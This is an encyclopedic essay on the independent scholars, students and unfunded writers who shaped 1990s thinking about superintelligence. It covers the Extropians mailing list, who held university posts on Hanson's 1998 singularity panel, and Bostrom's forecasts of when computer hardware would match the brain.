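# Independent scholars and unfunded researchers in early superintelligence thought

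## What did people mean by superintelligence in the 1990s, and what is an independent researcher?

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human mind. Scientists and novelists had considered the idea for decades before anyone worked on it steadily. When people began to do so in the 1990s, many had no laboratory supporting them. The researchers included a few professors, as well as doctoral students, programmers and people who had taught themselves. They put their papers on personal web pages and argued about them by e-mail. In 2000 some of them founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to do this work. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013.

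### Superintelligence and the singularity

Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, wrote the definition that later authors mostly adopted. Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science. A chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, would not qualify however well it played, because it does only one thing. A machine that could prove any theorem but could not hold a conversation would not qualify either, because it would lack social skills. The definition also excludes a machine as intelligent as an ordinary adult, which writers of the time called human-level AI and treated as an earlier stage.

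Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would run on a digital computer, networked computers, or brain tissue grown in culture. His definition also didn't specify how quickly it had to be developed, so a superintelligence that took two centuries to build would still qualify.

"Singularity", by contrast, names an event. Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, used the word in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a change he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. The essay gives the cause as "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence", in a passage that the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* reprints. Vinge thought this intelligence could come from computers, from people joined closely to machines, or from biological improvement of the brain.

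The standard argument for why one clever machine could change so much comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good described the mechanism in 1959 and in 1965 called it an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, including a better successor to itself. The successor could do the same, and the distance from human ability would grow with each round. The argument's most important gap is that it leaves open how hard each round is compared with the one before. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, the process slows down and there is no explosion. People were still arguing about this step thirty years later.

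The study of superintelligence began inside academia. In 1965, when Good published the paper people now cite, he held a post at Trinity College, Oxford. Vinge held an academic post in San Diego when he published his.

By the mid-1990s, "singularity" no longer always meant what Vinge had meant by it. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) used the word for a time when everything will be so different, and changing so fast, that nobody today can foresee life beyond it. Max More was a philosopher who headed the Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists in California. His version of the singularity does not require a superhuman mind, because enough ordinary progress could bring it about. The institute later printed a similarly loose definition beside Vinge's sentence and credited Vinge with both. It added that transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits,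 differ considerably over what a singularity is, and that some don't find the concept useful.

Someone in 1996 could expect very rapid change without expecting machines cleverer than people, or could expect such machines to arrive slowly. Robin Hanson used Vinge's sense of "singularity" when he organised a written debate on the subject in 1998, and that is the relevant sense here.

### The Extropians list

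Much of the arguing took place on the Extropians list, an e-mail discussion list that sent each subscriber's messages to all the others.

The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which More founded with Tom Bell in 1990, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. One of the founders, evidently More, recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students with no money had started the institute. More had gone to Los Angeles to write a doctorate on personal identity, as The Observer (1995) reported, and he met his co-founder there. The list followed in 1991, a date More (2001) pointed to in the institute's own history. More (1996) wrote that Perry Metzger started the list and very soon turned it over to others, which More (2001) confirmed. David McFadzean managed it from July 1996.

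Superintelligence was only one of the mailing list's topics. In October 1996 McFadzean (1996) posted the welcome message for new subscribers, which listed eleven interests they might have. One entry covered both artificial intelligence and artificial life. Others included life extension and cryonics, nanotechnology, voluntary alternatives to government, the use of art, and the economics of accelerating change. The mix also changed from month to month. In August 1996 a subscriber, Eugene Leitl, complained that technical discussion was completely absent, and More (1996) answered that the list sometimes concentrated on physics, neuroscience or computers and sometimes on philosophy and culture.

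In the welcome message, McFadzean also told newcomers that the list was for exchanging new information and was no place for "debating the basics". Anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect to be refuted and then ignored. Newcomers got a reading list, which included *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec and *Engines of Creation* by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, and advice to read the books before asking about their ideas. This made for quick, well-informed discussion among people who already had much in common. But agreement on the list is weak evidence for anything, since the people most likely to disagree had little reason to stay.

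That rule did not last in its strict form. In May, More (1998) announced that the list would split into two, one open to everyone, including opponents, where the basics could be debated, and one for institute members who wanted to discuss ideas in depth. Three months later Burch (1998), writing for the institute, published new rules on manners and expulsion. He explained that the early subscribers had mostly known one another in person, while many of the newer ones did not.

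There are several incompatible accounts of what survives of the list. In its first years it was private. Burch wrote that only members of the institute and other paying subscribers could use it, and Freeman (1996) recalled that anyone who wanted to forward a message had to ask its author first. Freeman saw one advantage in this, which was that people could speak with some confidence that their views would not get back to their employers, and More agreed that this had been one consideration. This suggests that some subscribers had jobs to protect and that what they wrote on the list was not part of those jobs.

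The list stopped being private in the summer of 1996. On 25 July, More announced that it had moved to a new server under McFadzean and that messages were now being archived. On 3 August, More (1996) told a subscriber that the archive was a couple of weeks old and that there was none for the first five years. Burch, writing from memory in 1998, said the list had changed servers a little over three years earlier, which would be 1995. More's messages are better evidence because he wrote them around the time of the change.

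Messages from 1996 and 1997 are in the public archive, and the welcome message of October 1996 warned subscribers that their postings would appear there. Another version, that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private, therefore cannot be right as it stands. The list's division in 1998 may have caused the confusion, though that is a guess.

The early messages may not have survived. In June 1999 one subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, mentioned that nobody had archived them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), a self-taught writer who would help to found the Singularity Institute the next year, compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him to relax, saying that he had practically all of the messages, back to 1991 or 1992, and believed that at least a couple of other people did too. This seems to contradict what More had written in 1996. Most likely,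 he was referring in 1996 to an archive that others could consult, and in 1999 to the files on his own computer.

Private copies of the old messages are of little use to a historian. Freeman pointed out in 1996 that publishing them would mean getting permission from a great many people or taking the blame for not asking. The public archive has roughly 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors, but it begins in July 1996. A claim that an idea about superintelligence first appeared in, say, 1997 is therefore hard to verify, because outsiders cannot check the five years of messages before the archive begins.

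### Holding a post and being paid for the work

An independent researcher works on a subject without a university or laboratory post. Unfunded work is work that no salary, grant or stipend paid for, even if its author held a post. People often confuse the two, usually by calling both "amateur". They assume that independent researchers have no funding, or that unfunded work comes only from people without posts.

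A university affiliation doesn't reliably show whether a researcher's work was funded. Ruth, an invented example, is a doctoral student in statistics in 1997, and her stipend pays for research on errors in crop surveys. In the evenings she writes a long essay on how soon machines might overtake people, and she posts it on her web page with the university's name under her own. The essay is unfunded, despite her affiliation. Two years later she leaves the university for an insurance company, and a reader who admired the essay sends her $5,000 so that she can take the summer off and write another. She is now an independent researcher, and her work is funded.

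For the question of who held a post, four categories will take in nearly everyone who wrote on superintelligence in these years:

- Faculty, meaning people with a teaching post or a lasting research post at a university, in any subject.
- Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, again in any subject.
- People employed outside research on the subject, such as a programmer at a bank or a lawyer in practice.
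- People with no affiliation, who had neither a university place nor an outside job.

Everyone in the last group is an independent researcher, as are most people in the group before it. The exceptions are people like a chemist in a company laboratory who writes about superintelligence at weekends. His post means he is not strictly independent, but his employer doesn't pay him to write about superintelligence.

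Whether someone counts as an independent researcher depends on the date, because people's affiliations changed. More was a graduate student when he helped to start the Extropy Institute. In 1996 he signed his messages as its president, and by 2001 he was also Senior Content Architect at the company ManyWorlds. Such signatures are the most convenient evidence of affiliation, and the list's rules encouraged subscribers to use them. Burch signed as an attorney, a director of the institute and a wilderness guide. Yudkowsky's 1999 signature gave his web page, operating system and keyboard layout but no employer, which is consistent with his having no affiliation but doesn't prove it.

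None of this shows who paid for the work. We can't infer funding from a title at the Extropy Institute, which Burch described in 1998 as staffed by volunteers. University posts are also hard to interpret. San Diego State employed Vinge to teach, and nobody would say it commissioned his essay on the end of the human era. But a professor's salary often covers some time for research of the professor's own choosing, and a student's supervisor may tolerate a paper unrelated to the thesis. In such cases the university supports the work without having decided to, and perhaps without knowing. A grant record, an acknowledgement in the paper, or the author's own account of how he supported himself can settle the matter. Without any of these, the funding should be recorded as "unknown".

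## How many of those writing about superintelligence held university posts, and what explains the number?

Two people who knew the Extropians described them in ways that are hard to reconcile. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, wrote that a new way of thinking about humanity's future was taking shape among leading computer scientists, neuroscientists and nanotechnologists. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, called the Extropians a "group of computer geeks and general high-tech freaks". Neither had counted the people he was describing. Bostrom wanted readers to take the movement seriously, and Goertzel was arguing with its politics.

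Professors can be counted, at least in small samples. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, one commenter in thirteen was a professor. The share was much higher, roughly half, among people who wrote the better-known books of the period.

### The thirteen commenters

In the summer of 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) limited comments to 1,500 words and promised an open debate on the Extropians list after Vinge had replied. Thirteen people contributed. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* also lists everyone Hanson invited, including himself. This makes the panel unusually useful, because we know who did not contribute as well as who did.

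| Commenter | Position in 1998 | University post | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Benford | Professor of physics, University of California, Irvine; also a novelist | Yes, faculty | Two biographies |
| Robin Hanson | Health policy scholar, University of California, Berkeley | Yes, fixed-term research | His signature |
| Nick Bostrom | Doctoral student in philosophy, London School of Economics | Student | His signature gives the department |
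| Michael Nielsen | Doctoral student in physics, University of New Mexico, finishing in August | Student | CV and date of dissertation |
| Anders Sandberg | Doctoral student in computer science, Stockholm University | Student | University profile |
| Damien Sullivan | Apparently a student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Student, not certain | His own messages |
| Damien Broderick | Freelance writer; honorary fellow, University of Melbourne | Honorary | Biographies; e-mail address |
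| David Brin | Novelist and essayist | None known | His own account of his books |
| Max More | President of the Extropy Institute; any paid job not established | None known | Signatures of 1996 and 2000 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No affiliation | None known | His signature |
| Alexander Chislenko | Not established | Not established | Biography does not cover 1998 |
| Peter McCluskey | Not established | Not established | Signature names no institution |
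| Mitchell Porter | Not established | Not established | Commercial e-mail address only |

Benford is the only one who was clearly a professor. University of Alabama Libraries' *BENFORD, GREGORY ALBERT, 1941-* lists him on the Irvine faculty from 1971 to 2006, and Project Hieroglyph's *Gregory Benford* gives the same starting date. He also wrote many works of science fiction, and it's hard to say whether Hanson wanted him as a physicist or as a novelist. His comment was two short paragraphs long.

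Hanson also held a university post, though not a faculty one. In a reply to Finney (1998), a programmer on the list, he signed as a "Health Policy Scholar" in Berkeley's School of Public Health. The letters RWJF before the title stand for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity that paid for such fellowships. Including him, two of the thirteen (15 per cent) held university posts, but only one (8 per cent) was faculty.

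Three more commenters were writing doctorates. Nielsen almost certainly wrote his comment as a student, although he had finished his dissertation by the time the open debate began in September. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) gives 1998 as the year of his doctorate in quantum information theory, and a list of writings published with an interview with him dates the dissertation 15 August. Hanson announced on 17 August that all thirteen comments were already on the web. The University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* lists Sandberg as a doctoral student in Stockholm from 1997 to 2003, working on neural network models of memory.

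Bostrom's signature is weaker evidence of a university post than it looks. In August 1998 he signed his answer in *FAQ* about what superintelligence is from the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, without mentioning his status there. A reader who saw only this message could have taken him for a lecturer.

E-mail addresses can mislead in the same way. Sullivan wrote from a Caltech address throughout the debate, but this doesn't show that he was studying there, because he was still using the address four years later, in the third month of a doctorate at Indiana University (Sullivan 2002, *Damien Sullivan update*). *Extro self-description* (Sullivan 1998) is better evidence, since it mentions "my advisor" in February of that year. He was probably an undergraduate, and he may have left Caltech before September.

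Broderick's Melbourne address reflected a more substantial affiliation. The reference entry *Broderick, Damien 1944-* describes him as a freelance writer since 1967 and a senior research fellow in English and cultural studies at the university. Australian Authors' *Damien Broderick* adds the word "honorary", which normally means a title and library access but no salary. Neither source dates the fellowship. He received a writing grant from Arts Victoria, the state arts body, in 1998, but the record doesn't connect it with his work on the singularity.

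Three people's jobs remain unknown. Transhumanism Wiki's *Alexander Chislenko* records that he moved from Leningrad to Boston in 1989 and joined internet start-ups in 1999 and 2000, but it doesn't give his job in the relevant year. McCluskey signed with his own web page, and Porter gave a commercial address in Australia. If all three were professors, the total would rise to four of thirteen, but nothing known about them suggests that they were.

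More announced Chislenko's death to the list in May 2000, and his signature on that message gives a doctorate, the presidency of the Extropy Institute and the post of chief executive of MoreLogic Solutions. That signature can't establish who employed him in 1998.

Few of these people drew a university salary, but at least seven of the thirteen probably had some connection with a university: Benford, Hanson, the three doctoral students, Sullivan and Broderick. Calling the group outsiders is therefore less accurate than calling them people of low academic rank, together with some writers and others who had no rank.

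None of the seven belonged to a department that studied superintelligence. Their subjects were physics, health policy, philosophy, computer science and literature. Sandberg's work on artificial neural networks came closest, but it concerned how memory works. Hanson had worked in artificial intelligence before he turned to economics, but Berkeley had taken him on to study health policy.

### The academics who sent nothing

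Hanson can't be blamed for the shortage of professors, because he invited plenty of them. Twenty-one people on his list did not send a comment. At least eight of these had a faculty position or had retired from one:

- Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of AI research
- Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist
- I. J. Good, by then retired from Virginia Tech
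- Freeman Dyson, the physicist, retired from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton
- Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist retired from Berkeley
- Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University
- Hal Varian and Brad De Long, both economists at Berkeley

Varian and De Long worked on the same campus as Hanson, so distance was no obstacle. Good had originated the argument under discussion.

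Counting Benford, nine faculty were invited and one replied. Of the other 25 people on the list, twelve replied. If being a professor had no influence on who replied, nine names drawn at random from the 34 would include one or no repliers about one time in eighteen. This is suggestive, but not enough to rule out luck.

The gap widens if "faculty" includes less conventional appointments. William Calvin, a neurobiologist, had an affiliate position at the University of Washington, Francis Heylighen did systems research at the Free University of Brussels, and Gregory Stock ran a programme at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles. None of them sent a comment. On this count, one of twelve faculty replied, compared with twelve of the 22 others, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

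Besides chance, familiarity is another rival explanation. Most of those who replied were regulars on the Extropians list, and people are more likely to do an unpaid favour for someone they argue with every week. Professors may just have been less likely to be regulars. With 34 people, there is no good way to separate the effect of being a professor from the effect of not being a regular.

Any single failure to reply is also weak evidence, since busy people ignore invitations and this one offered no fee or journal publication. Sullivan's Polymath list, a separate invitation-only discussion in the same circle, provides a rough comparison. Sullivan (1998) reported in June that about half of those he had first invited never joined. Hanson's 13 out of 34 is lower, but not remarkably so, and who the thirteen were is more notable than how many there were.

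People who had sent no comment could still join the September debate, as Finney did, but most of the professors did not take part. Fifteen selected messages from the debate survive on Hanson's site. Only two are by a serving professor, Vinge, who sent them through Hanson instead of posting them himself.

### What is wrong with the sample

Hanson chose the names from the people he read and talked to. The same few people keep appearing. When Sullivan set up the Polymath list, Hanson helped select its members, and Sullivan sought advice from Hanson and Carl Feynman, another of the 34. In a June message about the future of the Extropians list, McCluskey (1998) accepted that it was somewhat "inbred" and explained that most of the changes in his own ideas had come from Hanson. Both men were on the panel three months later.

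The choice of subject further limited who took part. Hanson asked for comments specifically on Vinge's version of the singularity and tried to keep the debate to it. A roboticist with his own forecast of machine intelligence and his own book to explain it in had less reason to take part than a student who had been arguing about Vinge online for years.

The venue was another factor, since an academic could be interested in these questions without having heard of the Extropians. In early 1998, for example, Sullivan's advisor lent him *Metaman*, Stock's 1993 book about human society and its machines merging into a single organism, which Stock had given the advisor at a conference. When Sullivan said he had come across Stock's name on the Extropians list, the advisor asked what "extropians" were. Sullivan couldn't easily say, and settled for "technophilic futurist libertarians".

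These distortions all push in the same direction, so professors probably make up a smaller share of the panel than of everyone who was thinking about superintelligence. The panel is good evidence about who argued on the internet but not about who wrote books, so a fair count needs a second sample.

### Books and papers, 1995 to 2001

Books leave a clearer record, because publishers print the author's position on the jacket. The seven below are mainly about machines that overtake human intelligence, except John Leslie's, which discusses them as one of several dangers to the human race.

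| Author | Book | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| John Leslie | *The End of the World* (1996) | Professor of philosophy, University of Guelph |
| Gregory Paul and Earl Cox | *Beyond Humanity* (1996) | Freelance palaeontologist; software consultant |
| Kevin Warwick | *March of the Machines* (1997) | Professor of cybernetics, University of Reading |
| Damien Broderick | *The Spike* (1997) | Freelance writer; honorary fellow |
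| George Dyson | *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) | Independent historian |
| Hans Moravec | *Robot* (1999) | Research post in robotics, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Ray Kurzweil | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | Inventor and company founder |

Faculty wrote three of the seven, or 43 per cent, but the figure depends heavily on which titles are included. It rises to three out of five if the list is limited to the titles later writers mention most often, which leaves out *Beyond Humanity* and *Darwin Among the Machines*. It falls to two out of six if Leslie's book is excluded on the grounds that it is really about extinction. A list this short can't support an estimate more precise than a third to three-fifths.

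This sample is itself biased towards professors. A publisher considering a book about robots inheriting the world has an obvious reason to prefer a professor of cybernetics to a programmer with a web page. A university salary also supports a writer for the year or two that a book takes. Kurzweil and George Dyson, Freeman Dyson's son, wrote without a university post, but Kurzweil had money from his companies and Dyson had a publisher's contract.

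Papers fall between the panel and the books in the share of writers who held university posts. The *Journal of Transhumanism* began in 1998 as a refereed web journal, and its early volumes contained several articles about machine intelligence. Moravec estimated when computer hardware would match the brain, Hanson asked whether a singularity was near, and Sandberg worked out the physical limits on a computer the size of a planet. All three had university affiliations, but only Moravec had a lasting post. The journal's typical authors were doctoral students and research fellows, and someone with no affiliation would have been an exception.

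The panel and the books together include twenty people, counting Broderick once, and four of them were faculty. That one-in-five share means little, because it would change if the samples had different sizes. The evidence instead supports a separate share for each kind of writing. Faculty wrote roughly a third to three-fifths of the prominent books and less than a tenth of the panel's comments. Most of the journal's authors were attached to universities but didn't yet have secure jobs there.

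Bostrom's claim about leading scientists was therefore partly right, since Moravec and Warwick were well-known researchers who expected machines to surpass people. Goertzel's description fits the Extropians mailing list better. A historian who reads only the list's archive will conclude that amateurs created the field, while one who reads only the books could reasonably credit roboticists.

### Did failed forecasts frighten academics away?

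Earlier failures in AI gave researchers who wanted grants good reason to promise something modest. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Good wrote in the same year that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, which had two years left by 1998. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to deep funding cuts after 1973. In the United States, the market for expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, collapsed in the late 1980s.

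Participants felt that respectable people disapproved of them. In a February message, Yudkowsky (1998) named AI and cryonics among the "frequently targeted technologies", and thought one use of the Extropians was to give psychological support to researchers who worked on them. When Yudkowsky said in September that he would defer to Eric Drexler on nanotechnology, Sullivan (1998) answered that most of the chemists he knew laughed at it. Outside the list the tone could be worse. *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the Observer (McClellan, 1995), introduced the Extropians as "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

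If fear for reputation were the main cause, the people with most to lose should have been the quietest, but on Hanson's panel the pattern was the reverse. Retired professors can say what they like, and tenured ones very nearly can, yet the retired professors sent nothing. The doctoral students wrote under their own names, though they would need jobs in a few years from people who might consider the whole subject foolish, and Bostrom put his department's name beneath an explanation of superintelligence.

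The subject did not ruin the careers of those who published on it, either. Minsky argued in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the earth. Moravec had been predicting the same since the 1980s while working at Carnegie Mellon. Warwick sought newspaper attention for his predictions and kept his chair. But these three were among the most visible roboticists and AI researchers of their day, and a young lecturer could not have counted on the same tolerance.

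This test can't detect people whom stigma kept away completely. A student afraid of looking foolish would never have joined the list, or would have joined under another name. Some subscribers valued the list's early privacy, which suggests that such people existed. We can conclude only that stigma did not silence the juniors who appear in the record.

It may have affected where people discussed the subject more than whether they wrote about it. A professor could write about superhuman machines for Oxford University Press, as Moravec did, and still prefer not to do so on a mailing list that a national newspaper had called a cult. Drexler, who was not a professor, was also selective about where he debated. When the debate turned to his claims, McCluskey (1998) was sure that Drexler would be interested in debating them in a proper forum, but added that it might be hard to find one he would accept.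 Some insiders had also tired of the topic. Sullivan wanted less "Singularity type stuff" on Polymath, a list he had only recently started.

### No department to apply to

Another explanation, which Broderick (2013) stated most directly, is that university posts are hard to find for people whose interests span every field. Asked in an interview what fascinated him, he named polymathy, the wish to know everything, and compared it to Nexialism, the novelist A. E. van Vogt's invented science of combining all the others. He remarked that it was hard to find a university chair as a Nexialist, but science fiction at least paid him something for playing with the same ideas.

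Bostrom's *FAQ* says that scientists, philosophers, sociologists, military strategists, legislators and many others would have to pool their insights to deal wisely with superintelligence. No university department in 1998 employed such a mixture of people. The subject also had no examiners, no established journal and no research council committee that would consider applications on it part of its remit. A student who wanted to work on superintelligence had to find a supervisor in another field who would tolerate the topic.

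In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) tried to make room for his work inside his own discipline by proposing a new type of philosophy whose aim would be prediction. In the subtitle, he promised to tell philosophers how they could make themselves useful. He revised the paper in October 1997 and again in September 1998, the month of the debate. He was a student who felt he had to invent a branch of philosophy for the work he wanted to do, which is good evidence that the work would not have been accepted in any existing branch.

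The lack of a discipline stopped universities from hiring people to work on superintelligence, which explains very well why nobody on the panel had a post in the subject. It explains much less about why so few were professors of any kind. A professor of robotics or philosophy who already had a salary could write about superintelligence without a new department, as Moravec, Warwick and Leslie did.

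The later careers of the younger panel members suggest a more ordinary explanation, which is that they were young. Bostrom, Sandberg and Nielsen were all in their mid-twenties in 1998, an age at which hardly anyone is a professor. Within ten years each had a research post at a university or institute. Bostrom was in the philosophy faculty at Oxford by the time he published *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Sandberg spent 2004 and 2005 producing a neuroscience exhibition for a Swedish travelling museum service, then joined Oxford in 2006. Nielsen became a federation fellow in Australia and later senior faculty at the Perimeter Institute, a physics institute in Canada. Hanson, who was older but had come late to economics, was an associate professor by 2003, according to a reader's letter in The Register's *‘I Married an Extropian’* (2003).

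By late 2007, four of these people held research or teaching posts, even though Benford had retired, so the figure of one in thirteen depends on when the count is made. The later appointments also fit Broderick's complaint, because the employers hired these people for their qualifications in existing subjects rather than for their thinking about superintelligence. Those subjects were economics, philosophy, quantum physics and, in Sandberg's case, the ethics of human enhancement.

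### People who stayed out by choice

Some people might have avoided universities on purpose. The Extropians were suspicious of governments, and governments pay for most universities. They also believed that technology was moving fast, and someone who expects the world to change completely within ten years has little reason to spend six years on a thesis.

Yudkowsky is the obvious example. In the debate he claimed that, with a computer as powerful as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an intelligence with superhuman technological ability within five years. In his contribution to the panel he mentioned T-shirts reading "Singularity 2005", and explained that the year was a target, not a prediction. A doctorate begun in the autumn of 1998 could easily have lasted past 2005. He didn't give this as his reason for having no university place, and there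 was more to his background than a calculation about dates, but the belief and the choice are at least consistent.

Distrust of universities on principle is a poor general explanation, because most of these people spent years in them. At least eight of the thirteen had a doctorate by 1998 or were working on one: Benford, Brin, Broderick, Hanson, More, Nielsen, Bostrom and Sandberg. Sullivan makes a ninth if we include people who started later. He asked the list for advice about graduate schools in 2001 and within a year was taking a class from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A belief in rapid change didn't keep them away either. Bostrom thought superintelligence might follow within a few years of adequate hardware, but he kept working on his thesis.

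Critics of the movement have proposed a different kind of self-selection, by ideology. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to it, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2024 that transhumanism, Extropianism and several later movements form a single bundle of beliefs with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Whether or not they are right about the roots, shared belief is a plausible reason why the same people turned up in every discussion, and why a curious outsider might read a few messages and leave. But it can't explain who held a university post, because Bostrom and Sandberg shared these beliefs as much as anyone and were inside universities from the start.

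Nielsen, the panel's most successful young academic, is the clearest case of someone choosing independence. He gave up a senior post in an established subject when he left the Perimeter Institute in 2008, and his CV describes the next seven years as "Independent research, writing, and advocacy". In 1998 hardly anyone on the panel could have made that choice, because only Benford had such a post to leave.

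## What did graduate students and junior researchers contribute, and who paid them?

Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg wrote about superintelligence while working in other subjects at universities, and they often gave figures that readers could check. Bostrom estimated when computers would match the brain. Hanson worked out how machine workers would affect wages and economic growth, and Sandberg asked whether a small group could use new technology to get far ahead of everyone else.

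### Bostrom's thesis and his paper on timing

Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics between 1996 and 2000, on observation selection effects. These are biases that arise because evidence only reaches people in a position to observe it. For example, a driver in a traffic jam who thinks the next lane is faster is often right, because the slower lane holds more cars and so more of the drivers who wonder about it. The thesis has little to do with artificial intelligence. It is unclear who paid for the doctorate.

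Before writing about brains and computers, Bostrom studied artificial intelligence as part of his first degree, at Gothenburg, and wrote a master's thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London in 1996, according to his curriculum vitae.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He first asked how soon computers would be powerful enough, and then how soon anyone would know how to program them. Most of the argument was already in version 1.1, which he dated 10 December 1997.

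He needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to answer the hardware question. His upper estimate assumes about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and he allowed 5 bits of information per signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he wrote as 10¹⁷ operations a second. The true figure could be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together and so carry the same information.

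Bostrom based his lower estimate on a comparison by Hans Moravec. The retina picks out edges in an image, and roboticists knew roughly how many operations a computer needs to do the same. Moravec worked out how much computing it would take to match each neuron in the retina and multiplied this by the number of neurons in the brain. The result was 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thousandth of the upper estimate. Bostrom saw no reason to think the retina was unusually inefficient. If anything, he expected evolution to have made a simple, ancient task like finding edges more efficient than abstract thought.

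The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months, in line with Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. The table repeats his calculation.

| Brain estimate (operations a second) | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
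|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower: 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | Early 2004 | Early 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| Upper, as he rounded it: 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| Upper, unrounded: 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | Spring 2015 | End of 2023 | 2015 to 2024 |

Bostrom probably used the unrounded figure, since his upper dates fit it. The choice makes little difference because, with exponential growth, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only three to five years. He could therefore guess at numbers such as 5 bits per signal without changing the dates much.

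More seriously, Bostrom put little trust in Moore's law after about 2012, but both of his upper dates come later. The lower estimate also requires programmers to replace groups of a thousand neurons with something much simpler that does the same job. He admitted that they might learn to do this only after building a whole artificial brain, which would be too late to help. He added that the first machines with enough power would be experimental supercomputers, and that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for their own.

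### How the hardware forecast turned out

Bostrom publicly tracked his forecast in dated postscripts. In October 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine capable of 10¹³ operations a second for $85 million, which was on trend or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he thought hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected, because IBM planned for its Blue Gene machine to run at over 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 2005.

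In October 2005, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This was about a quarter of what he had expected in 2000, but it exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power and fell within the period Bostrom had originally given. The record speed had doubled about every thirteen months since December 1997, close to the faster of his two rates.

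The upper forecast also held, although he wrote his postscripts too early to record it. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. This is a very good result for a student's extrapolation over more than twenty years, but it confirms only his forecast of computer speeds, not his estimate of the brain's computing power.

That estimate became less certain. The 2005 postscript discusses Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in great biological detail on a machine performing 2.28 × 10¹³ operations a second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain this way would need about 2 × 10¹⁹, a hundred times his old upper estimate. With the 10¹¹ neurons he had assumed in 1997, the result would be ten times higher, so he may have counted only the neurons of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer,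 in 2005.

In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that in outlining "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 he had not meant to deny that there was a case against. All things considered, he thought the chance of superintelligence by that date was less than 50 per cent. He had given no overall probability in 1997, and a reader could easily have inferred a higher one.

### The argument about software

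Bostrom had much less to measure on software. He didn't expect much from projects like CYC, whose staff had been typing facts and rules of thumb into a computer for more than a decade. If that were the only method, he wrote, it would not be absurd to believe that human-level AI would never come. He preferred to copy the way a child learns. Engineers would give a machine the brain's learning rules and initial structure, connect it to cameras and microphones, and educate it.

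The initial structure was the main difficulty. If our genes specify a separate, intricate circuit for every mental ability, neuroscientists might have to work out each one. Bostrom gave several reasons to think our genes don't do this. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The neocortex also looks much the same throughout, even across species, and the human one grew so quickly that detailed instructions for it had little time to evolve.

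From this he concluded that fairly little neuroscience would be enough. He offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years, which gave 2012. But his evidence concerns how much there is to discover, and something short can still be hard to find. Knowing that a safe's combination has only six digits doesn't tell you how long the safe will take to open.

He also attributed AI's earlier failures to weak hardware. Researchers in the 1970s had computers about as powerful as an insect's brain, and they got roughly insect-level intelligence. By 2005 the fastest computer had more than a hundred million times that power, but Bostrom still reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This suggests that hardware had not been the only obstacle, but the evidence is weak because few AI researchers could use such a machine.

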